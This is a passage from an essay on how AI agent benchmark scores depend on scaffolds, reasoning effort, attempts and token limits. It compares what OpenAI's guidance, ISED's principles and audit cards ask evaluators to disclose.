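The choice of scaffold can affect how models rank, even when every model is tested in the same one. Claude models did better in Browser-Use and OpenAI's models did better in SeeAct, so a leaderboard that used only one of these scaffolds would favour one developer's models, even if it disclosed every setting.

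Using a shared scaffold can also understate what every model can do. Kapoor and colleagues wrote a general-purpose scaffold for several benchmarks and compared it with existing scaffolds designed for specific ones. The specialised scaffold was more accurate in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, which asks agents to reproduce published research, and in 11 of 12 on a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified. The general scaffold was cheaper in 20 of 24 comparisons. Its scores are useful for comparing models run in that scaffold, but they are weak evidence of what a model cannot do.

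The specialised scaffolds also had faults. One for TAU-bench, a customer-service test, came from the benchmark's official code and included actual test examples in its prompt. The researchers spent about $1,000 on those runs before they found the leak by using language models to search the logs, and they discarded the results. The test was invalid even though every model had received the same leaked examples.

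Outside services can also change a setup without the evaluator's knowledge, so a report can disclose every setting the evaluator knew and still omit one that changed the score. Together AI, which hosts models, replaced DeepSeek R1 with a newer version under the same name. Another service could send successive calls to copies of a model stored at different numerical precision.

### More reasoning without higher accuracy

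According to the paper's abstract, higher reasoning effort reduced accuracy in most runs. The results section gives a weaker finding, that higher effort produced equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons, so some of the 21 may be ties.

If effort made no difference and there were no ties, chance alone would produce lower accuracy in at least 21 of 36 comparisons about one time in five. Kapoor and colleagues also ran most evaluations only once, and on a 50-task benchmark one extra success raises accuracy by two percentage points. The result is good evidence that more effort did not reliably improve accuracy in these setups, but weak evidence that it generally reduced it.

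The reasoning settings were also modest. For Claude models, "high" meant 4,096 reasoning tokens, a software library's default, and was compared with no reasoning. For OpenAI's o4-mini, high was compared with low, and OpenAI does not publish the token budget for either. McFadyen and colleagues later allowed newer models up to 16,000 reasoning tokens per call. The finding does not necessarily apply to a 2026 model at max effort, but it is a reason not to assume that a higher setting always raises a score.

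Some failures probably had little to do with reasoning. AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, includes an instruction not to guess, and Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes withheld a correct answer because it was unsure. On three benchmarks, agents ran into an obstacle such as a crashed browser or an unavailable file in roughly 40% of the tasks they failed.

### What evaluators are asked to report

Three sets of recommendations cover much of what a reader needs for the comparison procedure. OpenAI's list is for outside evaluators of frontier models, ISED's general principles are for evaluators of all kinds, and the audit cards by Staufer and colleagues are meant to show the circumstances of an evaluation. The table lists what each set explicitly names.

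| Information | OpenAI | ISED | Audit cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose or claim | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model and settings | Model and reasoning setting | Version, temperature and prompts | Version |
| Harness and tools | Yes | Only as part of the system tested | Yes |
| Attempts and retries | Yes | Not as a required field | No |
| Token limit | Yes | No | No |
| Time and money | Time and cost of the test | No | Evaluators' time, computing and funding |
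| How the score is calculated | For comparisons | Yes, with the formula or code | General method |
| Confidence interval | No | Yes, for almost all evaluations | No |
| Cheating by the model | Yes | No | No |
| Conflicts of interest | No | Yes | Yes, with pay and contract terms |
| Outside review | No | No | Yes |
| Tasks used for tuning | No | No | No |

OpenAI's list is the most useful for repeating a test of an agent. It covers turns, tokens, attempts, time, cost and the harness, as well as how the evaluators looked for cheating, contamination and refusals. But it omits uncertainty and who paid the evaluator.

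ISED covers both of those, but a report could follow its list of settings and still omit the token limit and the number of attempts. ISED also calls for enough detail to repeat the test, which would cover these omissions if the evaluator recognised that they matter. It also calls for reports to state how far people checked the automatic grader. Such checks can reveal errors that a confidence interval does not include.

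Audit cards focus more on the evaluators and the evaluation process. They cover who the evaluators were, how the developer chose them, what access they had, who reviewed their work and what would make the results obsolete. For the details of a benchmark's method, they refer evaluators to other guides. Staufer and colleagues found that only 7 of the 20 reports they examined specified the evaluators' resources, and none said what would make its findings obsolete.

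None of the three recommendations covers which tasks evaluators used for tuning or how many setups they tried. A report could follow all three and still not show whether the evaluator had adjusted the prompt on the scored tasks. OpenAI's request for elicitation methods comes closest to covering these details.

A report that combined OpenAI's budget fields, ISED's confidence intervals and the audit cards' conflict-of-interest disclosures would answer most of the questions in the procedure, leaving out only the tuning tasks and the rule for reruns. The disclosure about funding can be short. In its notes on Grok 4, Epoch AI disclosed that xAI paid for the evaluation and that Epoch AI kept control of what it published.

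### Cost, secrecy and reader overload

Full reporting takes work, and evaluators often have little time. Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that it could particularly burden small organisations. But recording a setting requires far fewer resources than running more tests. At an average of about $1.84 per run, repeating the whole Holistic Agent Leaderboard five times would cost about $200,000. Kapoor and colleagues left out a single test of Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web, which they estimated would cost $20,000.

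An evaluator who can afford only one run can report that at no extra cost, and software can record most settings automatically. Cost is therefore a reasonable objection to a standard that requires repeated runs or several harnesses, but a weak objection to one that requires only the settings of a completed run.

Trade secrecy is a better reason to withhold a scaffold than a token limit, because a developer may not want competitors to copy a strong internal scaffold. The developer can publish the score, label the scaffold as private, and add a second score from a public harness. Readers can then use the public-harness score for comparisons and treat the private-scaffold score as a result for the model and scaffold together.

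ISED suggests different levels of detail for the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the developer when information could help an attacker. It also recommends keeping part of a test set private. Both measures reduce what the public can check, so anything withheld still counts as an unknown in the comparison procedure.

A page of settings next to every score would make reports harder to read. Staufer and colleagues interviewed people who work on evaluations and heard that policymakers have little time and tend to read reports at a high level. Most reports assume a technical audience. ISED also warns that rigid templates can encourage evaluators to game them.

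A short label can show policymakers the score and the settings most likely to change a comparison. For Fable 5.1, the label might be "55.8%, mean of 15 attempts on each of 66 tasks, Claude Code, max effort, refusals not reported." The prompt, software versions and logs can go in an appendix or a public repository for other evaluators.

### When an omission does little harm

Some missing settings hardly affect a comparison. Model Y scores 60% at pass@1, pass@2 and pass@10, so a reader who knew its results never varied would not need the number of attempts. For model X, leaving out the number of attempts could hide a difference of 50 points.

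A token limit has little effect on scores once the success curve is flat. In tests by McFadyen and colleagues, HealthBench Hard scores levelled off within 16,000 tokens. If two evaluators used the harness from those tests with limits of 1 million and 5 million tokens, omitting the limits from their reports would probably make no visible difference to the comparison. However, the curve has to be flat for both models being compared, and a new model or harness may benefit from extra tokens that did not help an older one.

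Additional attempts can also eventually add little. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* pooled 127 runs of 2025 models in various setups, which together solved 165 of 290 problems (57%). Epoch AI estimated that even many more runs would probably solve less than 70% of the problems. That estimate does not extend to later models.

At that end of the curve, pooling 127 runs instead of 120 would change the score little, but the difference between one run and many would still be large. Gemini 3 Pro, a newer model than those in the pool, scored 38% on the same number of problems in an ordinary run. A report should therefore state whether a score came from one attempt or 100, even if the curve is flat at 100 attempts.

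An omission also does less harm when it affects both models equally. If one evaluator runs two models with the same undisclosed prompt, readers can't reproduce either score, but they can still see which model did better with that prompt. The result may not hold for other prompts, as the two browsing scaffolds showed.

Finally, the gap between two scores may be much larger than any plausible effect of the missing setting. If one model averages 90% over single attempts and another averages 10%, an unknown temperature is unlikely to reverse their order. An unknown harness might, if the lower-scoring model's harness kept losing the model's memory. Evaluators who have tested a range of values can report how much the score changed, so that readers don't have to guess.
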